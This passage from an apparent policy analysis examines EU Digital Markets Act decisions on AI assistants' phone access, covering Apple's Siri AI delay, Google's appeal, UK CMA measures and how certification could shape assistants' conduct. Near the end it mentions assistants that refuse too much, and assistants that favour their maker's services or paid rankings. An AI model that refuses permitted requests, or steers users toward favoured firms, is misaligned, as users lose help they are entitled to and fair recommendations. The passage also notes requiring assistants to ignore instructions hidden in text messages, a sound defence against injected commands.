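The Commission replies that nothing in the Act stops Apple from releasing Siri AI and that the decision was Apple's alone. It says Apple never made a concrete proposal that would comply and instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "That is not an option." Regnier added that no agent except Siri AI, "by the way, powered by Google", would have had an equal chance with iPhone users.

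Apple and the Commission may have been describing the same offer. If Apple had launched Siri AI in September 2026 and taken the full 18 months, rivals would have caught up in March 2028. Apple saw that delay as a careful introduction of a risky technology, but the Commission saw it as a period when only Apple's assistant could carry out tasks across the iPhone, while users got used to it and it learned their habits.

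Apple could fairly point out that Google has received similar extra time. Gemini keeps its exclusive functions until August 2027, more than a year after the decision, although Android has been subject to the Act since March 2024. Gemini was already on the market when the Commission acted, whereas Apple was asking before launch. If the Commission gives extra time only to companies that launch first, companies have a reason to launch without asking.

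The two sides also disagree about whether the Trusted System Agent would be enough once it was complete. If Siri AI had to send its own requests through this intermediary, with the same checks and delays, rivals would be on a fairly equal footing. If only rivals had to use it, Apple could make every competing assistant slower or less capable than Siri. The Commission's objections to the design are hard to judge from outside. In June, somebody used the website AsktheEU to request the Commission's correspondence with Apple and its internal assessments of the proposal.

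Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, held a "constructive" video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). But in mid-August Apple still had no timetable for launching Siri AI in the EU (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). iOS 27 came out in September without Siri AI for iPhones in the EU, and neither side has since announced a settlement.

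European iPhone owners currently have less than either side says it wants for them. They don't have Siri AI, and ChatGPT can't order a taxi for them either. Article 6(7) covers only functions available to Apple's own products, so Apple doesn't have to give ChatGPT the functions that Siri AI would have used.

The side button on European iPhones already opens the older Siri, so OpenAI could argue that Apple must share the button now, whether or not Siri AI ever arrives. Developers can formally request such access through the procedure that the Commission set out in 2025.

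### Google's appeal

Google has challenged both July decisions. On 28 September, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the Android decision, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google objects on privacy and security grounds. Google's president, Kent Walker, had said in July that the decisions "discount extensive evidence of user harm", as quoted in Thurrott's *EU Order Google to Make AI and Search Changes Under the DMA*. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) explains that Google fears the search data could expose personal queries to rivals without enough anonymisation.

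Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Android does let users install another assistant and make it the default, but it doesn't open screen automation to other services.

An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google still has to meet the deadlines unless the court grants a delay. The General Court took more than three years to rule in the European cases about Windows and Android. At that pace, it would rule on Google's appeal around 2030, when rival assistants might have been using the functions for two or three years. If Google won, those assistants could lose access to the functions, which is a risk for any company deciding now whether to build an agent for Android.

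### The agreement between Apple and Google

Neither decision covers the agreement under which Apple builds its models on Google's. Article 6(7) governs what other companies' products can do on a phone, not whose model an assistant uses. Regnier's remark about Google suggests that the Commission has noticed the connection, but it doesn't show that the Commission is investigating it.

Scott Morton has asked for an investigation, which would have to rely mainly on ordinary competition law. Bruegel (2026) notes that this route can take a decade to produce remedies. Investigators could demand the contract and check whether it discourages Apple from using other suppliers or gives Google any data from conversations with Siri AI. If the contract also limited what Siri may answer, competition law would offer a remedy only if those limits harmed competition.

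### Britain's narrower measures

Britain has so far concentrated on app stores and search. In commitments to the CMA, Google promises to review apps for the Play store fairly and objectively, to publish a transparency report each year on how it does so, and not to treat British developers worse for complaining about it to the regulator. These commitments might protect the maker of a rival assistant from arbitrary rejection by the store, but they would not give the assistant access to Computer Control, the framework behind screen automation.

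The CMA's proposed choice screen would offer assistants to British users of Google Search, which the EU's screens don't yet do. The two approaches are complementary. The CMA's might let users pick ChatGPT from a list, while the EU's might let ChatGPT do tasks that it couldn't do in Britain, such as booking a taxi.

### Permissions and values under the new rules

The Android decision concerns permissions. Once it takes full effect, Google will no longer be able to decide alone that only Gemini may operate a taxi app. But each assistant will still choose the taxi firm by whatever rule its maker sets, and the decision does not require that rule to be fair or even public.

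One rule in the Act, Article 6(5), could apply to an assistant's recommendations. It forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires it to set fair conditions for ranking. The rule already applies to Google Search. The Act's definition of ranking also includes virtual assistants, even when they give only one answer, so the Commission could apply the rule to Gemini if it added Gemini to the list. Gemini could not then favour Google Maps just because Google owns it. The duty to set fair conditions might also apply when a taxi firm pays for preference. But the rule would not cover Gemini's answers about the safety of the clinic's treatment, or which questions it refuses.

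Certification could also affect the values of rival assistants, because the line between a security requirement and a rule about acceptable answers is not always clear. Google could reasonably require an assistant to ignore instructions hidden in a text message, because they don't come from the user. But if it also required the assistant to refuse any purchase that Google's own policies class as harmful, a user who had left Gemini because it refused too much would meet the same refusals in ChatGPT, at least when asking it to act on the phone.

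The Commission's limits on the terms should rule out the more blatant versions of this, since a content policy has little to do with a phone's integrity. The demand for "advanced reasoning capabilities" is harder to object to on those grounds, but it could exclude some of the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues hope for. An advocate small enough to run on the user's own phone may be less capable than Gemini but still good enough to book a taxi. Its maker may also be a group of volunteers with no team to monitor attacks.

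The same limits also rule out some useful certification conditions, such as requiring an assistant to tell users when it takes commission or to say openly when it is refusing a request. These conditions would make it easier to compare assistants by their values, but Google could not impose them on rivals because they are not about privacy, security or integrity. If the Commission wanted such rules, it would need another legal basis and would have to apply them to Gemini as well.
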